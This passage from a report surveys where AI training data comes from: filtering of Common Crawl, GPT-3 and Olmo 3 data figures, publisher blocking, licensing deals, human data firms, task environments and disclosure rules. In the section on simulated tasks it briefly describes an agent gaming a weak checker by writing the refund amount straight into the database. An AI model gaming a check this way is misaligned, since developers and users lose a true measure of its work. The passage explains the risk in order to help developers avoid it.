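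A more useful comparison is with the web that people visit. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared a one-billion-token sample of a 2025 crawl with the million most popular sites among Google Chrome users. The sample had a similar mix of languages and topics, but less adult content and more German. The similarity is reassuring about broad topics, but it doesn't address Baack's worry about communities whose sites attract few links, since those sites are unlikely to be in the top million either.

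### From pages to a corpus

Common Crawl leaves nearly all the filtering to its users. Its director argues that researchers who study hate speech need it to be in the archive. People who build training corpora don't want most of what the archive contains, so they filter the pages in several steps.

Developers begin by extracting the text. A saved page includes menus, cookie notices and formatting code, so the extraction software has to pick out the parts a reader would probably care about. For *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, the developers extracted their own text from Common Crawl's raw files instead of using its ready-made plain text. The choice of software affects the finished model. *AICC* (2025) isolates this effect by applying identical filters to two datasets extracted in different ways and training models on 62 billion tokens of each. It concludes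 that more precise extraction produces better models.

Next, software identifies the language of each page. The *JoyAI-LLM Flash* developers kept only English and Chinese pages, and the most popular filtered versions of Common Crawl contain only English. A page in Swahili may well be in the archive but be used to train few of the models built from it.

Quality filters are more subjective. Some are simple rules, such as keeping only lines that end in a punctuation mark. Google's C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl from 2019, dropped every page that contained a word from a crowdsourced list of obscenities, which also removed harmless pages by and for gay and transgender people. Other filters use a classifier, a program that learns to recognise pages resembling a set of good examples. For Pile-CC, another popular version, the examples were pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three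 upvotes. Baack points out that Reddit's users are a fairly uniform group and include some toxic communities, so their votes are a doubtful measure of quality.

Developers of more recent corpora use language models to judge text. To make FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had a model score half a million samples of web text for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a smaller program to predict those scores and kept the text it scored at least 3. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that less than 10% of the parent dataset, FineWeb, meets this threshold.

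Removing duplicates also discards many pages. Identical copies are easy to find, but comparing billions of pages pair by pair for near-copies would take far too long. The usual shortcut is *MinHash*, which breaks each page into short runs of words, turns every run into a number with a scrambling formula, and keeps only the smallest number. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number equals the share of their combined runs that appear in both. Repeating this with ten different formulas gives each page ten numbers. Two pages that share 80% of their combined runs will match on about eight of them, so the software can compare these numbers instead of the full pages.

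*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) gives counts for most of these steps. The paper describes a corpus of European Portuguese built from Arquivo.pt, Portugal's national web archive, rather than Common Crawl.

| Stage | Documents left | Discarded at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| After filtering by web address | 3.44 billion | |
| After text extraction | 1.65 billion | 52% |
| After rule-based quality filters | 731 million | 56% |
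| After removing duplicates within each collection | 148 million | 80% |

A quality classifier and a search for duplicates across collections then cut the text from 176 billion tokens to 41 billion. Deduplication removed a larger share of the remaining documents than the quality classifier did.

Many developers never make these choices themselves, so the choices of a few dataset builders can affect a great many models. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a small model with a fully documented training run, takes its web text from two ready-made datasets, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, and relies on their filters. Its developers designed the training so that no document would be repeated, but they didn't check for overlap between the two datasets, so some pages probably were. BigScience, an international research project, included filtered Common Crawl text in its corpus partly to make its models comparable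 with earlier ones.

### GPT-3's figures, checked

For GPT-3, OpenAI started with 41 monthly portions of Common Crawl from 2016 to 2019. Filtering reduced the text from 45 terabytes compressed to 570 gigabytes, or 1.3%. The second figure is almost certainly a compressed size too, though the GPT-3 paper doesn't state this. The filtered text held about 400 billion tokens, which would take up about 1.6 terabytes uncompressed at roughly four characters per token of English.

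OpenAI's classifier learned to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had upvoted from unfiltered web pages. It gave each page a score between 0 and 1, and chance decided the rest:

probability of keeping a page = 1 / (2 − score)⁹

OpenAI always kept pages with a score of 1. The probability of keeping a page was 42% at a score of 0.9, under 3% at 0.5, and 0.2% at 0. OpenAI used this method rather than a fixed cut-off to keep some pages that didn't resemble its examples. Removing near-duplicates then shrank the datasets by about 10% on average.

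The filtered pages joined four other datasets:

| Dataset | Tokens available | Share of tokens available | Share of training mix | Times read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages linked on Reddit) | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 1% | 3% | 3.4 |

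People often confuse two of these columns. Baack and Common Crawl's website both state that more than 80% of GPT-3's tokens came from Common Crawl. That is true of the tokens OpenAI collected, but OpenAI sampled the smaller datasets at a higher rate during training, so Common Crawl supplied only 60% of the tokens the model was trained on. Training also used less than half of the filtered pages.

The GPT-3 paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. The model trained on 300 billion tokens, 22% of them from WebText2. That is 66 billion tokens, or about 3.5 passes through WebText2, but the paper's figure is 2.9. A more serious error affected the test results. OpenAI tried to remove benchmark text from the training data, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

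### A corpus that anyone can inspect

*Olmo 3* (2025) is a better guide to recent practice. It documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that releases its training data and code as well as its models.

The developers started with 104 Common Crawl releases containing 252.6 billion documents. They applied rule-based filters, kept only English documents and removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion, or 3.8%. This percentage isn't comparable with GPT-3's 1.3%, because it counts documents instead of bytes and covers many more crawls. The crawler revisits many addresses, so a large part of the discarded 96% must be extra copies of pages they kept.

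The developers added academic PDFs, computer code and other sources to the web pages, for a total of 5.9 trillion tokens, about 20 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Two short training stages followed. One used 100 billion tokens of the best text, along with practice material in mathematics, coding and answering questions. The other used up to 100 billion tokens of a mixture that included long documents. These stages made up about 3% of the larger model's training, but developers use them to teach specific skills, so a source's share of tokens can be a poor measure of its importance.

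### Does Common Crawl supply 70–90% of training data?

Common Crawl's *Submission to the UK's Copyright and AI Consultation* (March 2025) describes the archive as the source of an estimated 70–90% of the training tokens for nearly all the world's large language models. The post gives no calculation or reference for this estimate, and Common Crawl has since marked it as obsolete. Common Crawl was arguing for a copyright exception at the time, so it had a reason to stress its own importance.

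The claim is reasonable for some well-documented models. About 80% of the *OPEN-1B* mix comes from the web, nearly all of it through Common Crawl. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti put the share for Meta's first LLaMA model at over 80%. GPT-3, at 60%, is below the range.

Common Crawl's website now gives a different number, 64%, from a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study. This number is a share of models, not tokens. The study found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive. The true share could be higher, since some developers didn't disclose their sources. But 64% is well below "nearly all", and none of the 47 models is recent.

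No public evidence supports the claim for today's frontier models. Baack lists Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI among the companies with their own crawlers, and Anthropic has one called ClaudeBot. A leaked document described Meta collecting data from about 6 million websites. Companies like these can fetch most of the same pages themselves, and they don't publish what goes into their current training data. They may still use the archive, especially for older pages that have since changed or disappeared, but outsiders don't know how much they use it.

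If "nearly all" is a simple count of models, the claim may be close to true, because thousands of small models reuse a few public datasets. But it would then describe a typical model on a download site, not the few models most people use.

### The dispute over paywalled news

On 4 November 2025 The Atlantic published an investigation of Common Crawl by the journalist Alex Reisner. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, he found that the archive contained millions of articles from subscription publications, including The New York Times, The Economist and The Atlantic itself. Many news sites send the full article to every visitor and then run code in the browser that hides the text from people who haven't paid. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run that code, so it saves the whole article.

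Common Crawl replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that it doesn't go behind paywalls, log in to websites or use any method to evade restrictions. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The crawler takes what the site's server sends to anyone, which hardly counts as evading restrictions. But the publisher clearly didn't mean to give the article away, and a company that trains on the archive gets it for free.

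Common Crawl's answers about removals are less convincing. The New York Times asked it to delete articles in July 2023, and the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers, made the same request a year later. In December 2024 Common Crawl's lawyer told the Alliance that it had removed about 50% of the content from "the data archive". Reisner found large numbers of articles from both still there, and no content files modified since 2016. Rich Skrenta, the executive director, told him that the file format doesn't allow deletion.

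In its reply, Common Crawl confirmed that it can't edit old files without breaking them, so it keeps a publisher's pages out of later crawls and blocks access to the old ones through its search tools. Perhaps the lawyer meant that by "removed", but a publisher was unlikely to understand it that way. The search tool also showed "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, and gave wrong results for more than 1,000 other domains. Common Crawl said this reflected how it builds its indexes and wasn't deceptive. At least one publisher had taken the result as proof of deletion, although anyone who downloads the files directly can still read the articles.

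Reisner also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023. Common Crawl said such donations cover a small fraction of its needs and give donors no control over what it collects. Skrenta put its running costs at "millions of dollars", so together the two gifts could have covered between a few percent and a quarter of a year's budget.

The publishers have since become more organised. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that CNN, NBC and USA Today were among 20 publishers that opted out in April 2026. *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, from News/Media Alliance, the trade group behind their letter, demands deletion and, among other things, a ban on any use of the archive for AI. Tobitt's *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*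 (2026) reports that a second trade group, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter in June. The group's lawyers were considering whether Common Crawl's assurances about removals amounted to misrepresentation.

### Telling crawlers to stay away

Publishers can also try to prevent the copying, usually with *robots.txt*, a text file at the top level of a website that contains instructions for crawlers. To keep OpenAI's training crawler off the whole site, a publisher adds the lines "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /". Crawlers can ignore these instructions, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite research which found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed them.

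Even when crawlers obey a site's robots.txt file, the site's text can still end up in training data. The file doesn't affect pages that a crawler has already saved. A site that blocks GPTBot may still allow ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a user asks about them, and the text can enter training data if OpenAI trains on those chats. A publisher also can't control copies on other people's sites. Search Engine Journal's *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini* describes a July 2026 lawsuit alleging that Google obtained pirated books and articles through Common Crawl, which had collected them from other domains. No court had ruled on the claims when the article was published.

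Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the robots.txt files of the million most visited sites in September 2025. These are the shares that blocked each crawler completely:

| Name in robots.txt | Purpose | Sites blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Training data for OpenAI | 10.6% |
| CCBot | Common Crawl's archive | 9.5% |
| ClaudeBot | Training data for Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Google-Extended | Training data for Google | 8.9% |
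| ChatGPT-User | Pages requested by ChatGPT users | 6.5% |
| GoogleBot | Google's search index | 4.0% |

Popular sites block crawlers more often, and 25.2% of the top thousand blocked GPTBot. PPC Land gives a higher figure of 35.7% for August 2024, up from 5% a year earlier. It seems unlikely that so many sites changed their policies, so the two counts probably use different lists of sites or definitions of blocking.

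The largest differences in blocking are among news outlets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied 3,668 of them, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. It wasblocked by 58.0% of politically neutral outlets, 19.6% of left-leaning ones and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Some outlets, such as Le Monde and the Washington Post, allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others because they have licensing deals. Blocking has probably become more common since the study. Search Engine Journal cites January 2026 data showing that 79% of top news sites blocked at least one AI training crawler.

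### What is left after the blocking

If careful newspapers leave open web archives and partisan sites stay, the remaining text should become more partisan. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found signs of this in FineWeb. From its 2020 portion to its 2025 portion, the share of tokens from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share of hyperpartisan right-wing content rose from 19.3% to 24.8%, and the share of hyperpartisan left-wing content rose from 18.9% to 22.4%.

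The last two percentages presumably refer to a narrower category, such as political text, because hyperpartisan outlets can't plausibly supply almost half of a general collection of web pages. The comparison also can't separate the effect of blocking from other changes over the five years, such as what people publish and which sites the crawler favours. The direction of the change fits the blocking data, but the size of blocking's effect is uncertain.

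Blocking has had little visible effect on general quality. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from domains that now bar Common Crawl from those pages, but the share of FineWeb that counts as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Common Crawl also cites a 2025 conference paper which found that models trained only on text from sites that allow crawling acquire general knowledge almost as well as other models. The older crawls remain available, so developers can still get 2019 articles from newspapers that now block crawling.

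### Training only on open text

A more radical option is to use only text whose owners have given permission to everyone. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected about 7.6 terabytes of text that is either in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. They excluded licences that forbid commercial use and avoided sources they suspected of "license laundering", in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under a false open licence.

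The result differs greatly from a normal corpus. Computer code makes up 63% of it, and government and legal documents make up another 16%. Web pages account for only about 3%, although the team searched 52 Common Crawl releases for pages with an open licence. Many pages mention such a licence only because it covers a single photograph, so the team checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand. The team also transcribed more than 470,000 hours of openly licensed YouTube videos.

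To test the data, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on 28 billion tokens from several corpora. Their filtered mix beat three earlier openly licensed corpora on every benchmark. FineWeb, made of ordinary unlicensed web pages, was best on most tests, but the open mix won on two that focus on science and academic knowledge. The open mix did noticeably worse on tests of everyday common sense. One likely reason is that it has few personal blogs, hobby sites and sports pages, which people rarely publish under an open licence.

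Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 1 trillion tokens. It beat 2023 models of the same size and training budget, including Meta's first LLaMA, on more than half the benchmarks, and was especially good at coding. Qwen3 8B, a newer model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than Comma on most tests.

Openly licensed text can produce a decent model, but there may not be enough of it for a leading one. Even to train Comma on 1 trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues planned to reuse some sources six times. For a second version, trained on 2 trillion tokens, some sources were repeated up to 16 times, and earlier research suggests that so much repetition brings diminishing returns. To train on 20.7 trillion tokens, as *JoyAI-LLM Flash* did, a developer would need far more openly licensed text than Kandpal and colleagues found, or permission to use other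 text.

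## Training data that is bought, licensed or made to order

Developers who need more data than the open web offers can pay for it. Some sellers are newspapers that license their archives, and others are companies that hire doctors to correct a model's answers. News reports often call all the sellers "data brokers", but these businesses are very different from a firm that sells people's home addresses.

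| Supplier | What the developer gets | Usual basis for the price | Where it enters training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data broker | Records about people the broker doesn't deal with directly | Set of records | Unknown for frontier models |
| Content owner | An archive or live feed of articles, posts, books or images | Fee for a few years' use, or a price per item | Mostly pre-training |
| Intermediary | A collection assembled from many owners | Image, word or hour of video | Pre-training or post-training |
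| Human data firm | Written answers, ratings and simulated tasks | Hours worked or finished tasks | Mostly post-training |

Some companies fit more than one row. Socialgist sells collections of forum and social media posts, and it has also registered in California as a broker of personal data.

### Personal data brokers

Under California law, a data broker is a business that knowingly collects and sells personal information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. Reddit isn't a broker when it licenses its own users' posts, but a company that gathers and resells those posts could be. Brokers also sell addresses, credit histories and predictions about how people will behave. The data can be cheap. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) mentions a week of data on visits to a Planned Parenthood clinic that sold for $160.

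California is the best place to look for a link between these brokers and AI developers, because a state law, SB 361, requires brokers to say whether they sold consumers' data to a generative AI developer, or shared it with one, in the past year. The state released the first answers in March 2026, in a registry of more than 500 brokers that includes General Motors and T-Mobile, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026) counts 32 brokers, or about 6%, that reported selling to AI developers.

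Some brokers do business with AI companies, but the registry reveals almost nothing about frontier models. The law counts anyone who designs, builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system as a developer, according to Mobile ID World's *California Expands Data Broker Disclosure Requirements with New Privacy Law SB 361*, so the buyer could be OpenAI or a three-person start-up that has adapted an open-weight model. Stanford HAI notes that little is known about how developers use the data, and that no rule requires them to give details.

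We know the names of nine of these brokers from *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC. It lists 33 brokers that reported dealings with buyers in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, including nine that also reported sharing data with AI developers. Most of the nine are better known for business information than for files on private individuals. Brandwatch and Meltwater track news and social media, Moody's and PitchBook sell financial information, and Similarweb estimates web traffic. Some of their data may never enter training. For instance, Moody's and PitchBook let Claude search their databases while it answers a customer's question, and a broker might well report that as sharing data with a developer.

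The answers may also be wrong. After EPIC published its list, seven of the 33 brokers said their entries were inaccurate and they hadn't dealt with those foreign buyers. Two of the seven, Clay Labs and Warmly, are among the nine that reported AI developers. Other brokers may have left out sales. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that only 9% of the 522 brokers registered in 2025 fully met a separate set of reporting rules, and compulsory outside audits don't start until 2028.

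There is very little evidence that personal data brokers supply frontier developers. Stanford HAI's *Companies That Buy and Sell Your Data* (2026) calls the extent of brokers' influence on AI development unclear. No regulator appears to have published a finding that a frontier developer trained a model on a broker's personal data. Developers have a fairly weak reason to buy a list of addresses and credit scores for pre-training, because it would teach a language model little and create legal trouble. If a developer did buy one, the only public sign might be another "yes" in California's data broker registry.

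Since August 2026, data brokers have had to act on deletion requests that Californians can send to all of them at once through a single system. More than half a million people had signed up by mid-August. A deletion request to a broker does not change a model already trained on the data.

### What content owners charge

Content licences are much better documented, because some of the sellers are listed companies. The best example is Reddit, which was selling its data to AI developers by early 2024. OpenAI had already used Reddit users' votes to choose web pages for GPT-3. Reddit's draft stock-market prospectus describes two products: live access to public discussions, and data for training models. Reddit then had over one billion posts and 16 billion comments.

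In January 2024, Reddit signed data licences worth $203 million in total, for terms of two to three years, and expected at least $66.4 million from them that year, according to company filings reported by Fortune (2024). The $203 million total is about 1.2 cents for each post and comment on the site at the time, though customers could also get newer ones.

Reddit includes licensing revenue in "other revenue" and doesn't report it separately, so the "other revenue" figure is an upper limit on licensing revenue. The figures below come from Reddit (2025), The Next Web's *Reddit Q1 revenue jumps 69% to $663m, and shares rally 9%* and Boursorama's *Reddit plonge de 17 % sur fond d'érosion de son audience*.

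| Quarter | Other revenue | Total revenue | Other revenue as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $36 million | $585 million | 6.2% |
| January to March 2026 | $39 million | $663 million | 5.9% |
| July to September 2026 | $48 million | $895 million | 5.4% |

Licensing is growing, but Reddit's advertising is growing faster. This matters for the renewal of its deal with Google, which reportedly pays $60 million a year. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Reddit Stock Is Dropping*, the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that Reddit's executives had discussed whether renewing was still in the company's interest. Google's AI increasingly answers questions on the search page, so fewer people click through to Reddit and see its advertisements. According to IBTimes UK's *Reddit's Estimated Visits Fell 13% in October* (2026), Reddit was losing an average of more than a million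 search referrals a week that month, and it planned to test a version of the site outside the US mainly for people who log in. Such a site would also be harder to crawl for free.

Reddit's shares fell about 9% on the news, reducing its market value by $3.2 billion, which is more than 50 years of Google's reported payments. Investors were probably worried about much more than the licence fee. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, has said that the partnerships with Google and OpenAI remain valuable to both sides.

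The public usually learns the size of publishers' deals from press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's May 2024 agreement with News Corp, the Journal's parent company, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using OpenAI's technology. It later reported that Amazon's 2025 agreement with The New York Times was worth $20 million to $25 million a year. Academic publishers have disclosed more of the figures themselves. Wiley reported $40 million in AI licensing revenue for the year to April 2025. Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, announced an initial payment of $10 million from Microsoft in 2024, with further payments until 2027.

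News publishers' agreements with AI companies cover different uses. Amazon may train its models on New York Times articles and show summaries of them in its products. Other agreements cover only quotations and links in a chatbot's answers. A "partnership" with an AI company is therefore weak evidence that a newspaper's articles are in the company's training data.

Shutterstock, an image library, reported $104 million in AI licensing revenue for 2023. Its finance chief told Reuters that early deals with Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple were worth $25 million to $50 million each. Shutterstock could sell the same pictures to all four because the licences weren't exclusive. Developers may therefore pay a lot for data that gives them no advantage over each other.

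### Collections assembled from many owners

A developer that wants a million photographs from thousands of owners usually goes to an intermediary. In April 2024 Reuters published some of the few prices available for this market. Defined.ai, which sells data to several large technology companies, gave typical rates of $1 to $2 per image, $2 to $4 per short video and $100 to $300 per hour of longer film. Text cost about a tenth of a cent per word.

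At that rate, an 80,000-word book would cost $80. In late 2024, HarperCollins offered authors a deal under which an AI company paid $5,000 per title for three years' use, split equally between author and publisher. That is more than 60 times as much. Quality may explain part of the difference, but a developer that buys from the publisher also gets clear permission from a company that could otherwise sue it.

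Even at the bulk rate, buying text would cost too much to replace crawling the open web. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens are roughly 4.4 trillion words, which would cost $4.4 billion at a tenth of a cent each. Developers could negotiate a large discount, but they would still have reason to crawl what they can and pay mainly for data they can't easily get elsewhere.

Intermediaries also make it harder to trace the data. One of Defined.ai's suppliers told Reuters that he paid the owners of photos, podcasts and medical data 20–30% of the value of a deal. Data sold this way passes from the owner to the supplier, then to the intermediary and then to the developer. If the first seller didn't have the right to sell the data, the developer may never find out, because it has only the intermediary's assurance.

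### People who write and rate answers

OpenAI's 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* is still one of the clearest accounts of what human data firms provide. It describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. They first wrote good answers to requests, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 requests.

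The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives each answer a score, r. Training adjusts the scores so that they predict the rankings as well as possible:

probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index. If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so OpenAI could learn a lot from each ranking. In the last step, OpenAI trained the language model to give answers that earned higher scores.

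Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. By their ratings, training on a few tens of thousands of requests improved the answers more than the extra parameters did.

Frontier models now do well at most tasks that a non-specialist can write or grade, so developers increasingly pay for experts. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, bankers and programmers for this work. In October 2025 it raised $350 million at a $10 billion valuation. It said at the time that it was paying contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. That is roughly 17,600 hours of work a day, or about 2,200 people working full-time.

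Surge AI was larger than Mercor. Reuters reported that Surge, which had never taken outside investment, brought in over $1 billion in 2024, compared with a reported $870 million at Scale AI. Surge's customers included Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three data suppliers are private companies, so these figures come from the firms or unnamed sources, not published accounts. Much of the revenue goes straight to the contractors.

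Contractors usually have to sign confidentiality agreements, and many see only a code name for the project. Even someone who spends months writing training data may not know which company's model it is for.

### Simulated tasks

Developers also buy *task environments*, which are practice versions of real work for AI agents. For an agent that will process refunds, a supplier might build a copy of an online shop with invented customers, write an instruction such as "refund the damaged lamp but not the delivery charge", and add a program that checks the shop's records afterwards. The developer then trains the agent in the copy using reinforcement learning.

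The checking program is hard to get right. If it only tests whether the customer received the correct amount, an agent could pass by typing a number straight into the database, and training on the task the developer paid for would then teach the model to cheat.

The difficulty of the tasks also matters. One common training method compares each attempt's score with the average for that task, then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the above-average attempts. If two of eight attempts succeed, and a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.25, so the successes score 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Suppliers therefore have to keep building harder tasks as models improve.

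The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Surge set up a team to build environments, and newer firms specialise in building them. One of these firms, Mechanize, founded in 2025 by former Epoch AI researchers, offered software engineers salaries of $500,000 for this work, according to TechCrunch.

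### What a shared supplier can learn

A supplier has to know what its customer's model does badly. It can infer from a large order for tax problems that the customer is working on tax advice. If the customer wants environments that its model solves about a quarter of the time, the supplier also learns roughly how capable the model is, possibly months before its release. Suppliers that work for several leading developers may therefore know more about how unreleased models compare than anyone who publishes a ranking.

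Some details of made-to-order training data have leaked. In June 2025 Business Insider found thousands of pages of Scale AI's project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. They covered work for Google, Meta and xAI, and included instructions that Google had marked confidential. Scale then switched off public sharing.

That same month, Meta invested about $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale said it would remain independent and protect its customers' data, but Meta's rivals now had to trust a supplier with close ties to a competitor.

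Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, or 17% of Scale's reported revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. OpenAI confirmed that it was also ending its work with Scale. In July, Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors.

The investment probably explains most of Google's decision, but not all of Scale's problems. OpenAI said it had started reducing its work with Scale months earlier because it wanted more specialised data. Scale's new chief executive blamed the layoffs partly on hiring too fast. TechCrunch reported that researchers at Meta's new AI laboratory kept using Surge and Mercor, and that some thought Scale's data was worse. If they were right, Scale would probably have lost some business even without the deal.

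Switching suppliers doesn't remove the problem, because the others also serve several developers. Employees also move between suppliers. In September 2025 Scale sued Mercor and a former employee, alleging that he had taken more than 100 confidential documents about its customers. Mercor said it had no interest in Scale's trade secrets and had offered to have the files destroyed.

Scale has a further conflict of interest. It created SWE-Bench Pro, one of the benchmarks that developers use to report progress in coding, and it sells training data to some of the companies whose models the benchmark helps the public compare. Even if Scale gives no one the answers, its training data and its benchmark may reflect the same idea of a good coding task, so its customers' models could do better on the benchmark than on other work.

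### Conversations with chatbots

AI companies also get data from their own users at almost no extra cost. Conversations show what people ask for, where a model misunderstands them and how they correct it. This data is most useful in post-training, as with the customer requests that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. OpenAI may train on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, but by default it doesn't use data from business customers. Anthropic adopted a similar policy for consumers in August 2025. It keeps chats for up to five years if users allow training and for 30 days if they don't.

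A company with hundreds of millions of users has a source of data that new competitors can't buy. Outsiders can read the privacy policies, but they can't tell how many conversations a company selected or how it used them.

Chat histories can also be sold to a new owner. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its business up for sale. The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. Some users had discussed suicide or eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists. The records also included risk scores the company had given to flagged users.

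The opening bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed one day before Character.AI chose it. It offered $10 million in cash, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential, as Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* (2026) reports. Forty-two attorneys general objected that the agreement didn't restrict what the buyer could do with the data, including reselling it, according to Engadget's *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat histories*.

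Both sides could cite Character.AI's privacy policy. According to *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information* (Athrappully, 2026), the policy promised that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" but also allowed the company to pass on users' data in a sale of its assets. Many users who read the policy would have remembered the promise, and few would have thought about bankruptcy. The attorneys general argued that state and federal privacy laws restrict the sale whatever the policy allows.

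On 2 December Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs as the winner, with a bid worth $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. By then the backer was publicly known to be a venture fund called Octave, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, Character.AI said the deal "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because the new owner would keep the service running and users would keep their accounts. It also said it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. This improves on the original plan, though it may not protect children who had registered as adults.

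The price gives a rough idea of what the conversations are worth. Without the minors' accounts, about 19 million US accounts remain, so the buyer is paying at most $1.30 in cash for each. That price also includes the app, the brand and all the accounts in other countries. Nothing public indicates that Smirks and Pangs plans to train models on the chats or sell them to a developer. If it did sell them, it might not appear in California's registry, because as the app's new owner it would have a direct relationship with the users and so wouldn't count as a broker.

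Disney is paying $20 million for a separate, permanent licence to some of Character.AI's technology. If the licence includes models trained on users' chats, Disney will benefit from the chats without receiving them. Neither sale is final until a judge approves it, and the court in Delaware has scheduled a hearing for 7 December.

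## What developers disclose about training data

Until recently, developers could choose how much to tell the public about the data they crawl, buy and collect from users. The EU and California now require them to publish summaries. The leading companies' summaries are mostly too vague to show whether a particular newspaper, person or test question was in the training data. Lawsuits and technical tests have revealed more, but usually years later or for only a few works.

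### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have scored AI companies on openness since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, still the latest on the index's website. The team gives each company one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it satisfies for its main model. Twenty of the indicators are about data. One requires the company to name its five largest sources of licensed data, and another requires the name of its web crawler and a way for sites to opt out.

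The team asks companies to submit reports on themselves. If a company doesn't, the team gathers public evidence. In 2025 it used an AI agent to help with this, and people checked the agent's findings. Companies can then clarify their practices. For the crawling indicator, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* cites a help page, a system card and a contact address for complaints about the crawler. Companies get points for disclosing their practices, whatever those are, so a high score doesn't mean that a company obtained its data fairly.

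In December 2025, the 13 companies scored in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) averaged 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data and training compute were among the areas where companies disclosed least. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, compared with 74% a year earlier.

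The fall of 17 points exaggerates the change, because the team scored a different set of companies. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged under 22. These are the scores of the nine companies in both editions:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
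| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Average | 55 | 49 |

Even the scores behind the six-point fall in the last row aren't directly comparable. The team rewrote the indicators for 2025, added new topics and required more useful detail, so a company that disclosed the same things as before could lose points. Mistral and Anthropic also stopped writing their own reports, and companies that write their own tend to score higher.

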